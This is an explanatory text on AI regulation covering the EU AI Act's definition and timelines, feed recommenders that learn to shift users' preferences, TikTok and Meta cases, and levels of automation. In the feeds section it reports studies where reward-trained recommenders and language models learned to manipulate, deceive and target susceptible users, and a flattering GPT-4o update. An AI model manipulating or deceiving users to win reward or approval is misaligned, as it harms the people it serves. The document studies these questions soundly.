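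Self-learning mattered less to the outcome than the claimants' argument might suggest. The court found the system insufficiently transparent and verifiable, and a secret list of indicators written by people is as hard to challenge as a secret neural network. The judges also noted that the authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, which created a risk of bias against poorer residents and migrants. This bias comes from people's decisions about where to use the system, so it can arise even if the software does not learn.

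The court did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22. A report could not by itself justify a penalty, but it could lead to an investigation, and the court considered that serious enough to count as an interference with private life. After SCHUFA, claimants could argue that inspectors draw strongly on such reports. But the comparison is imperfect, because a low credit score nearly always led to refusal, whereas an investigation may find nothing.

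*Algoritmes en grondrechten* (2018), a study for the Dutch interior ministry by Max Vetzo, Janneke Gerards and Remco Nehmelman of Utrecht University, had already distinguished rule-based algorithms, which follow instructions that people wrote, from self-learning ones, which derive patterns from data. It examined their effects on fundamental rights concerning privacy, equality, freedom and procedure. The distinction is most useful for procedural rights, because someone challenging a self-learning algorithm's decision may need to see the training data and the error rate, not just a rule and the facts of their case. It matters less for privacy, because SyRI's vast collection of records would have been intrusive with either kind of algorithm.

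### The AI Act's definition

The AI Act does depend on a distinction of this sort. Article 3(1) defines an AI system, and the Act's duties for AI systems do not apply to software outside that definition. The Commission published guidelines on the definition on 6 February 2025, as Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes its ‘guidelines’ for defining ‘artificial intelligence systems’* reported, and formally adopted them on 29 July. *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides the definition into seven elements. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

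Two of the elements exclude very little. The system must be "machine-based", which covers all hardware and software, even biological computers. It must also have objectives, either stated by its developers or implicit in how it behaves. The Commission distinguishes these objectives from the system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider has in mind. An AI office assistant's objective might be to answer questions about documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with its work.

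The phrase **"varying levels of autonomy"** means that the system must be able to act with some independence from people. This excludes only systems that work entirely under manual control. A program that needs someone to type in the data still meets this condition if it produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. Taken literally, even a pocket calculator might meet it, since the person who keys in a sum does not specify the answer. Despite the wording, the Act does not rank systems by their autonomy here and requires only that they have some.

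**"May exhibit adaptiveness".** Adaptiveness means the system can keep learning after its release, so the same input may later produce a different result. The word "may" makes this optional, so a spam filter that learned from labelled emails and has not changed since is an AI system. SyRI could have been one too, even if it never learned while in use.

The element **"infers"** mostly determines which software the definition covers. The system must infer from its input how to generate outputs, and the Commission applies this to how developers build the system as well as to how it runs. Machine learning qualifies, as do methods that reason from knowledge encoded by experts. The Act's preamble excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The guidelines list four groups of software that may fall outside the definition: programs that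 speed up or approximate established methods of mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics (rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer), and very simple predictions.

The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The European Commission adds that a recommendation becomes a decision if it is applied automatically. This meaning of "decision" is narrower than the one in the SCHUFA ruling, under which a score can be a decision even when a bank employee formally makes the final choice.

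### Where the line falls

The definition does not separate van Otterlo's inference algorithms from his learning algorithms. It divides both classes, as the guidelines' own examples show.

| Program | Class | AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Database query for last month's customers | Inference | No |
| Chess program that looks ahead using fixed rules | Inference | No |
| Expert system that diagnoses illness from encoded medical knowledge | Inference | Yes |
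| Forecast that repeats last week's average temperature | Learning, barely | No |
| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | Learning | Yes |

The line between AI and other software is hardest to draw among inference algorithms. People write the rules of an expert system, just as they write a database query, but the expert system combines its rules to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down. A chess program also works out moves that nobody wrote down, and the guidelines elsewhere list search methods among the techniques that count as AI. It is therefore difficult to see a principle that separates expert systems from chess programs.

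The European Commission's guidelines mention linear and logistic regression in their passage on excluded optimisation systems. Lenders have long used logistic regression, which estimates a probability by giving each input a weight, to score applicants. If the exclusion is read broadly, many credit scoring systems would fall outside the Act, although it lists the assessment of creditworthiness as a high-risk use. A narrow reading seems better, because the examples in that passage are programs that make other calculations faster, such as one that helps a satellite network allocate bandwidth, and they do not judge people. The Commission also suggests that many years of established use may be a sign of basic data processing, even though a method's age has no bearing on how much harm it can do.

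Van Otterlo's simple insurance rule is probably not an AI system under the Act, because people wrote it. A program that learned to turn down the same applicants would be one. The Act treats risk assessment for life insurance as high-risk, so only an insurer that used the learned program would have to meet the Act's requirements. Whether the Act covered SyRI could also have depended on its risk model, which the government refused to disclose.

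### Risk tiers and dates

Duties under the AI Act depend mainly on what a system is for, and the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements. The Act prohibits some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring and harmful manipulation. High-risk systems are allowed, but their providers must manage risks, check data quality, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. For a third group of systems, the only duties concern transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Separate rules for general-purpose models depend on what the models can do.

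*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the AI regulation entered into force on 27 July, days before most high-risk duties would have begun. The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026.

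| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definition of an AI system and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, and most of the rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions, and the duty to mark AI-generated content for systems already on the market before August 2026 |
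| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses on the list |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

In December 2026 the AI Act's prohibitions are in force, but a provider of AI credit scores has another year before the high-risk duties apply. Those duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards.

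### Use or autonomy

The best argument for regulating by use is that harm depends on how a system is used. The same image classifier can sort holiday photographs or screen patients for cancer, and only the second use calls for much oversight. Autonomy is also easy to reduce on paper. If duties increased with autonomy, a company could avoid some of them by having an employee click "approve", though the SCHUFA ruling made this kind of evasion harder. SyRI would have ranked low on most scales of autonomy, because officials decided what to do about each report, but it intruded on private life as soon as the agencies linked their records, before any official had made a decision.

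The argument against regulating by use is that a list covers only the uses lawmakers thought of, and that it relies on the provider's account of the system's purpose. A list suits a credit score better than an AI agent with access to someone's email, files and bank account. Such an agent may have no listed use, yet it can make payments that are hard to reverse, which puts it at the top of Safin and Balta's scale of agency. A use-based law can also impose the same heavy duties on a program that rejects applicants by itself and on one that only advises a careful recruiter.

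The Act partly allows for this. A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk tier if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people cannot be exempt. For systems that remain in the tier, human oversight must be proportionate to their risk, autonomy and context, but whether most of the duties apply depends on the system's use.

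Some critics think the Act's duties are too heavy, however they are allocated. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes only postponed the problem. Lighter duties for less autonomous systems would address part of this complaint, but they would also bring back the incentive to add a reviewer who doesn't actually check the decisions.

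On balance, a system's use is the better starting point for regulating decisions about people, and the AI Act's exception for systems with little influence already spares some of the more harmless ones. The Act's definition of an AI system is harder to defend because it makes protection depend first on a system's technique rather than the harm it could do. Article 22 of the GDPR can still cover a human-written rule that falls outside the Act, but not if an employee genuinely reviews each refusal.

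## Feeds that learn from and change their users' behaviour

A feed is the stream of posts or videos that an app such as TikTok or Instagram selects for each user. The software that selects them is a recommender system, and most large ones belong to van Otterlo's class of optimising algorithms. Article 22 of the GDPR rarely covers them, because the choice of a single video almost never affects anyone seriously. But a feed may make hundreds of these choices for one person in a day. Any harm builds up gradually and is hard to trace, because the feed adapts to what the user watches and may also be changing the user's tastes.

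### The reward loop

A simple recommender repeatedly shows someone an item, records the response, updates its estimate of how well the item does, and uses the new estimates to choose what to show next. The designers decide which response counts as the reward, such as minutes of viewing. Suppose nine people have watched a cooking video for an average of 4 minutes, and a tenth person watches for 14. The system moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the new result, to 4 + (14 − 4)/10 = 5 minutes. Real systems also use data about each person, so the same video can have a high estimate for one user and a low one for another.

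A feed that always showed the item with the highest estimate would never collect data on new ones, so feeds have to balance showing items with high estimates against trying others. Suppose the best video found so far gets 5 minutes of viewing on average and a randomly chosen one gets 2. If the feed shows a random video a tenth of the time, its average falls to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7 minutes. In exchange for that 0.3-minute loss, the feed has a chance of finding a video that averages 7.

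*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, a 2022 paper on how recommendations alter tastes, sets out the standard mathematical description of the problem. The description starts with a set of states *S* and a set of actions *A*. A reward function, *r*: *A* × *S* → ℝ, gives a number for each action in each state, and a transition function, *g*: *A* × *S* → Δ<sup>*S*</sup>, gives the probabilities of the states that could follow. In a feed, the state might be the user's present tastes, the action the item shown, and the reward the minutes watched. The transition function then describes how watching the item changes the user's tastes. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose an item in each state.

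The simple recommender ignores the transition function because it treats every showing as a separate event. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize its total reward over a sequence of actions. If some items tend to leave users in a state that brings more reward later, the system will learn to show those items more often, even if nobody has written down the transition function.

### Rewards for changing the user

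Suppose a feed can show one of two items today. Item A suits the user's present tastes. Item B suits them slightly less, but it changes those tastes so that the user watches more tomorrow.

| Item | Minutes today | Minutes tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 12 |

A system that optimises today's viewing picks A, and one that counts both days equally picks B. Designers often give later rewards less weight. If a minute tomorrow is worth *w* minutes today, the system picks B when 4 + 8*w* is greater than 5 + 5*w*, that is, when *w* is greater than one third. A system that picks B gets its extra reward only because the user has changed.

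Showing B may not change every user's tastes. If it does so with probability *p*, and a user whose tastes stay the same watches B for 4 minutes again tomorrow, the expected reward over the two days is 4 + 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 8 + 4*p*. This exceeds A's 10 minutes only if *p* is above one half. A system that could identify the susceptible users would get a higher expected reward by showing them B and everyone else A.

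Item B may be harmless or even good for the user, such as a first chess lesson, or it may be the first of many videos about losing weight. The reward would be the same. The change can also happen without anyone intending it. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) gives the example of an online shop whose recommender learns to increase sales by shifting customers' preferences, at the customers' expense. The paper predicts that policies of this kind will arise as companies optimise for long-term engagement. By 2019, Google researchers had used YouTube to test a recommender trained by reinforcement learning.

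A feed that optimises only today's viewing can also change people, though its training never rewarded it for doing so. It may show sad videos to someone who lingers on them, and that person may become sadder and linger longer. An algorithm can also change people's behaviour without learning. The game Pokémon Go places virtual creatures around the real world for players to catch, and van Otterlo reports that it had led players to take 144 billion steps. Companies could pay for more creatures near their shops to attract customers.

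### Experiments on feeds

Facebook carried out two very large early experiments. One, published by Robert Bond and colleagues in 2012, covered 61 million adult users during the 2010 US congressional elections. Nearly all of them saw a message at the top of their feed encouraging them to vote, with the faces of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. One group of roughly 600,000 saw the message without faces, and another of about the same size saw no message. Public records showed that people who saw the faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than those who saw no message. The researchers estimated that the message produced about 340,000 extra votes, mostly among friends of people who saw it. The experiment did not test the ranking of posts.

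The second experiment did change which posts people saw. For a week in 2012, Adam Kramer and colleagues hid some of the emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 users. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points. The largest effect was only about 0.02 standard deviations. The 2014 paper caused an outcry mainly because Facebook had not asked users for specific consent.

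Consent also matters when a company tests a safety feature. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10 per cent of its users. Bloomberg had reported this from an internal review. Nobody in the control group had agreed to go without the changes. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A single case cannot show what effect the changes would have had.

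More recent experiments have mostly been about politics, with mixed results. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes a 2023 experiment that reduced reshared content in people's feeds and found no effect on polarised opinions. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect in 2025, when they targeted hostility directly. They used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days, moving posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or partisan animosity up or down. Users' feelings towards the other party warmed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale when they saw less of this material, and cooled by about the same amount when they saw more.

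*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 adult social media users, whom survey companies recruited between July and October 2024. Four of the rankings aimed to reduce polarisation, and the fifth added news to increase people's knowledge of it. The researchers specified ten main outcomes in advance, including mental health, political knowledge and support for partisan violence, and combined surveys with records of what people did on the platforms. They found a significant fall in polarisation and significant effects on positive experiences and active time on the platform, but none on the other seven outcomes. The three effects are unlikely to be due to chance, because if the rankings had changed nothing, ten independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would give three or more false positives only about 1 per cent of the time. The result suggests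 that polarisation and mental health can respond differently to the same change of ranking.

A 2026 paper by Germain Gauthier and colleagues compared X's own ranking with a chronological feed by assigning nearly 5,000 US users to one or the other for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some issues, such as the war in Ukraine, though they did not become more hostile to the other party. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse this. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following in the chronological feed. A feed can therefore have lasting effects by changing which accounts a person follows, even if it doesn't change their underlying tastes.

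These experiments show that ranking can affect what people do and think, usually by a small amount, but not that any feed learned to have that effect. In most of them the researchers chose the new ranking, and Gauthier and colleagues measured what X's algorithm did without examining what its training had rewarded. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer, because its controlled experiment varied the reward for engagement and the degree of personalisation. Combining engagement rewards with personalisation increased polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme content. But the experimenters set the ranking rule in advance, so no system had to learn that polarising its audience would be rewarded.

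### Evidence that systems learn to influence people

To show that a system has learned to change its users, researchers need to find it choosing items that earn less reward now but change the user in ways that earn more later. They also need to check that it stops doing so when the change no longer increases later reward. Outsiders can hardly test this on a commercial platform because they do not know the reward function or how much weight it gives to later days, so most of the evidence comes from simulations.

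*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) trained recommenders on simulated users and scored their recommendations against three sets of tastes: the ones users ended up with, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed under a random feed. In the main comparison, a system trained only for engagement scored 7.49 on users' final tastes, but −0.08 on their original tastes and −1.09 on the random-feed tastes. A second system, penalized during training for causing unwanted shifts, scored 5.28 on final tastes, 6.21 on original tastes and 4.57 on random-feed tastes.

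The ordinary system had therefore changed its users so that they liked content they would previously have got nothing from. This is good evidence that training for reward can produce such behaviour without anyone programming it. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice, because the researchers had to decide how easily the simulated users' tastes would change. Real people's tastes also depend on things outside the feed, such as television and friends, and real people get bored.

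It is also debatable which changes a feed should avoid. A person who asks an app to help them enjoy classical music wants their tastes to change, so a system that kept those tastes fixed would fail them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues for this reason against preventing all change, and proposes that recommenders learn people's meta-preferences, the preferences they want to have. This suits the classical music example, but works less well if a feed can also change someone's meta-preferences, since a person who has become absorbed in dieting videos may sincerely want to become more absorbed.

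Developers create a similar incentive when they train language models on users' approval. In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate and deceive to win good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving normally with the rest, much as a feed might show item B only to the people it works on.

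In a milder case involving a real product, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have weakened the training that had kept flattery in check. But flattery is more like item A than item B, because it can win people's approval immediately, without changing them first. The episode shows that a model can learn to please its users in ways that are bad for them, but not that it learned to change them.

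### Manipulation under the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

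In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission interprets the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques as covering those that a system learns in training without anyone intending it, for example because they earn good ratings from people. The word "purposefully" could have excluded such techniques. The ban applies to effects as well as aims, so a regulator does not have to prove what the developer wanted.

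Most feeds would still fall outside the ban. Someone who spends 8 minutes on videos tomorrow because of item B has not clearly lost the ability to make an informed decision, and is unlikely to have suffered significant harm. A feed that drew a vulnerable teenager into thousands of videos about self-harm would be a much stronger case. Even then, the regulator would have to show that the selection was a manipulative technique rather than a poor choice of content. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, avoids most of this difficulty.

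### The Digital Services Act and TikTok

The DSA requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors that their recommenders use. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Article 34 requires these larger platforms to assess systemic risks, including how their recommenders' design contributes to them, and Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks.

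The Commission has issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. The first, in February, concerned addictive design. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission objected to infinite scroll, among other features, because a constant supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called these findings categorically false. The second, in July, concerned protecting minors.

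The third, on 6 November, concerned the recommender behind the For You feed. Commission officials told journalists that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender before. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Investigators deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. Watching hundreds of videos in a row about what someone eats in a day may be harmful even if a single one is not.

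TikTok's defence depends partly on "dispersion", a technique that avoids recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. TikTok's 2025 risk assessment rated the wider category of engagement risks medium-high before such measures and medium afterwards. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the lower rating relied on how many rule-breaking videos TikTok had removed. Dispersion deals with videos that break no rules, so the number of removals cannot show whether it works. The assessment also gave little information about what the feed shows people after the first video on a theme.

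The Commission considers TikTok's measures ineffective. It says that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' stated preferences, stop relying on viewing time, and make the controls easier to find. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". It can respond before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its annual revenue.

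Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They also obtained internal documents and data, but Martin reports that an official said they had not really needed the exact algorithm. This makes sense because, under Articles 34 and 35, the Commission has to show that the feed's design creates a risk and that TikTok handled it badly. Neither point depends on whether the system learned to make its users sadder. The Commission could bring the same case against a feed that followed a fixed rule such as "show three more of whatever the user last watched to the end".

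### The American trials and settlement

Plaintiffs in the United States have relied on older law about harmful products and deception. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who says she became addicted to their platforms as a child. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), the companies were liable for designing their services to be addictive. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quotes a campaigner who welcomed both this verdict and one in New Mexico the day before. The trial judge upheld the $6 million verdict in June, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. AP (2026) reported that Meta appealed in July.

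In a larger case, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland in August. Without admitting wrongdoing, Meta settled within ten days with 52 attorneys general, including those of US territories and Washington, D.C. It will pay them a maximum of $17.1 billion. About $5 billion of this depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting comparable obligations (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). A separate agreement with Texas brings the potential total to about $18 billion (AEI, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026). Even if paid in full, the main settlement would be only about 8.5 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

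Under the settlement, Meta must let teenagers switch to a chronological feed, hide like counts from them by default, and limit their daily and night-time use, but it can keep infinite scroll. The chronological feed removes the reward loop from the ranking of posts, but only for teenagers who choose it. Critics such as Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law project object that the settlement relies too much on parents and leaves the default algorithms in place. The settlement also leaves claims by individuals and school districts unresolved.

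Some commentators think courts should not treat feeds as products. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that plaintiffs' lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as design defects. According to the article, this largely nullifies Section 230, the US law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users publish, without Congress repealing it. The article also disputes the scientific basis for calling heavy use an addiction. The editorial argument is more convincing for ranking than for infinite scroll, which works the same way whatever the posts contain. It is also more convincing for a ranking that reflects a view about which posts are worth reading than for one that only maximises viewing time.

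### Effects, signals and learning

None of these rules requires proof that an algorithm learned to change its users. The closest is the Commission's KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children.

| Rule | What it depends on | Does learning by reward matter? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A manipulative technique, distorted behaviour and significant harm | Only indirectly, because the software must be an AI system |
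| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Risks from the platform's design, and what it does about them | No |
| Los Angeles verdict | Harm from an addictive design | No |
| Meta's settlement | The features Meta agreed to change | No |
| Proposed KIDS Act | The signals behind recommendations to children | Partly, because these signals often supply the reward |

The focus on effects is sensible for most purposes. A teenager who sees a thousand videos about weight loss is no better off if a fixed rule selected them, and a regulator can count the videos without access to the training code. But the regulator usually has to wait until the feed is already affecting people, whereas a rule about rewards could apply before release.

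However, a rule about signals does not fully remove the incentive to change users. Suppose a platform stops counting minutes and asks people to rate each item out of ten. Item A gets 5 on both days, while item B gets 4 and then 8. A system that adds up both days' ratings still picks B. The incentive comes from counting the later response of a person the system can influence, whether that response is a minute of viewing or a rating. The word "solely" in the KIDS Act proposal also leaves room for evasion, much as it did in Article 22, because a platform could add a rating and give it almost no weight.

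Lawmakers could instead forbid systems from optimising beyond the present visit. That would remove the reward for item B, but it would also prevent a platform from training its feed to avoid videos that people later regret watching. A penalty for unwanted shifts, like the one tested in simulation, is more precise, but someone has to decide which shifts are unwanted and check that the penalty works. To check the penalty, an inspector would need the reward function and the training records. Meta's settlement gives an independent auditor access to staff, systems and raw data, but only to evaluate whether Meta is making the agreed changes.

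## Ten levels of automation between human and computer

A robot or vehicle that makes a mistake may hit something before anyone can correct it, whereas a video feed can replace a bad recommendation with a better one. Engineers who build machines in van Otterlo's physical class have therefore closely studied how to divide decisions between the computer and the person in charge, and whether that person can take over in time. Their best-known scale has ten levels and originated in work on underwater machines.

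### The undersea scale

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot that did varied work alone. Supervisory control was a compromise in which a person sets the task and watches while the computer handles short stretches of it. A system from their laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could unscrew a nut this way. The operator recorded half a turn of the arm, and the computer repeated it, pulling after each turn, until the nut came free.

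Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens reworded the ten levels in 2000, and most authors now use something close to their version.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Sets out all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person agrees |
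| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a set time |
| 7 | Acts by itself and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | Acts by itself and reports only if asked |
| 9 | Acts by itself and reports only if it calculates that it should |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

If the operator is distracted, a system at level 5 waits for an answer, while one at level 6 goes ahead with the action. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards, so the scale measures both who makes the decision and what the person is told about it.

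A level also describes the official arrangement, which may not match how people use the system. A clerk who approves every result without checking it is officially working at level 5, but the outcome is the same as at level 7.

Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. The FAA's design standard, *Automation*, included a table of levels in 2003, and carmakers and AI researchers have since produced their own scales.

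### Four functions instead of one

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also changed what the levels apply to by dividing a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. For example, hospital software might diagnose a patient by itself and leave the doctor to choose the treatment.

The conflict alert that air traffic controllers use is a clear case of an uneven profile.

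| Function | What happens | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The system collects aircraft positions and heights from radar | High |
| Analysing it | It projects the flight paths and warns of aircraft that may come too close | High |
| Choosing an action | The controller decides which aircraft should turn, climb or descend | Low |
| Carrying it out | The controller radios the pilots, who fly the manoeuvre | Low |

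If an engineer scores these functions from 1 to 10 and gets 9, 8, 1 and 1, the average is 4.75, which rounds to level 5. At that level, a computer carries out its recommendation once a person agrees, but the alert doesn't recommend or carry out anything. An airliner's collision avoidance system has a different profile because it also tells the pilots to climb or descend, though they usually fly the manoeuvre themselves.

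Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens meant designers to pick a level for each function, then check how it affects people's workload and awareness of the situation, and whether it leads to excessive trust or loss of skill. Designers then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

### Routine work and breakdowns

Researchers had long suspected that automation helps most of the time but leaves people worse prepared when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. An operator who no longer does a task may stop following it closely and then have to take over without warning.

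Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted one system as more automated than another if, all else being equal, it automated the same function at a higher level or automated a later function. This rule cannot rank two systems if one does more of the analysis and the other more of the choosing, but none of the experiments included such a pair.

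For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree and runs from −1 to 1. If performance improved with each step up through three degrees of automation, tau would be 1. If the lower two degrees tied and the highest was better than both, tau would be 0.82. They treated results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant, so tau could easily be 0 in a small experiment even if automation had some effect.

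| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and the person took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing and what it will do next) | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to improve routine performance and worsen performance after a breakdown. The results for workload and situation awareness were borderline, and in two experiments people with more automation reported a much higher workload.

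Whether a designer should accept the trade-off depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose extra automation saves 2 minutes on each routine job but adds 100 minutes to each job where it fails. It saves time overall if it fails in fewer than one job in 51. The designer would need a different calculation if a failure could kill someone.

Six of the experiments compared systems that only inform people with systems that also help choose an action. In these, tau rose to 0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the risk increases most when automation starts choosing actions, and advised keeping people involved in those choices wherever they may have to take over. This is plausible because people remember a decision better if they made it themselves. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance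 after a breakdown, so the figure of −0.90 is based on little data.

The meta-analysis also cast doubt on the common advice that a medium level of automation is best. Each increase in automation seemed to bring some extra risk along with its benefits, even at low levels.

### Evidence from control rooms

Most of the people in these experiments were students with a few hours of training. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. More automation improved routine performance in one of those four, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after the automation broke down, and it found no effect.

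In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) reanalysed four older studies in nuclear power plant simulators. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the crew stepped in only when something failed. The researchers searched the data for moments when a crew had lost track of the plant, and had experts examine 17 probable cases. They concluded that the performance decline the theory predicts did not occur.

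Two further studies, both from 2002, tested software that guides operators through written procedures and can carry out some of the steps. In the first, people worked more efficiently with automated procedures, but the degree of automation had no effect on their workload, their situation awareness or how they handled failures. This result fits the benefit side of the trade-off but not the harm. The participants were mostly engineers working alone, though, and they did not have to use the software.

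*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports the other procedure study in full. Licensed crews performed realistic tasks at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual. Contrary to the theory, situation awareness rose with automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance when automation failed did not appear.

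Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that the experiment tested how crews handled a failed valve in the simulated plant, while the software guiding them worked throughout. Software that helps people manage faults might well help them with a faulty valve. A test of the theory would have required the software itself to stop working or suggest a wrong step. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the two halves of the trade-off.

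They also dispute the measure of situation awareness. Crews rated how important various readings were at a given moment, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning had already answered this criticism, saying that the measure responds to changes in the scenario and worked well in another experiment. That suggests it measures something real, but not necessarily what an operator needs to know when a procedure goes wrong.

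The crews' ratings fit the theory better than their performance did, because crews reported more difficulty staying involved at higher degrees of automation. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight, and suspect that eight crews in each condition were too few to reveal differences in how well they handled failures. The experiment was large enough to detect other effects, such as the rise in situation awareness, but it may have missed this one. A Bayesian analysis would help because it can estimate how strongly the data favour no effect over an effect of a given size.

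The laboratory and control-room studies therefore differ in who took part, how realistic the work was, and what failed. The last difference matters most because it means the published control-room result does not contradict the laboratory finding about people who lose their automation. The control-room result is still a good reason not to assume that findings from students will hold for trained crews. A fairer test would have licensed operators run a realistic plant and then receive bad advice from the software.

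### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in 2012 that the department stop using levels of autonomy. It argued that levels draw attention to the computer rather than to how the computer and its operator work together, which matters more. People also misread the levels as stages to advance through, and assume that a vehicle operates at only one level at a time.

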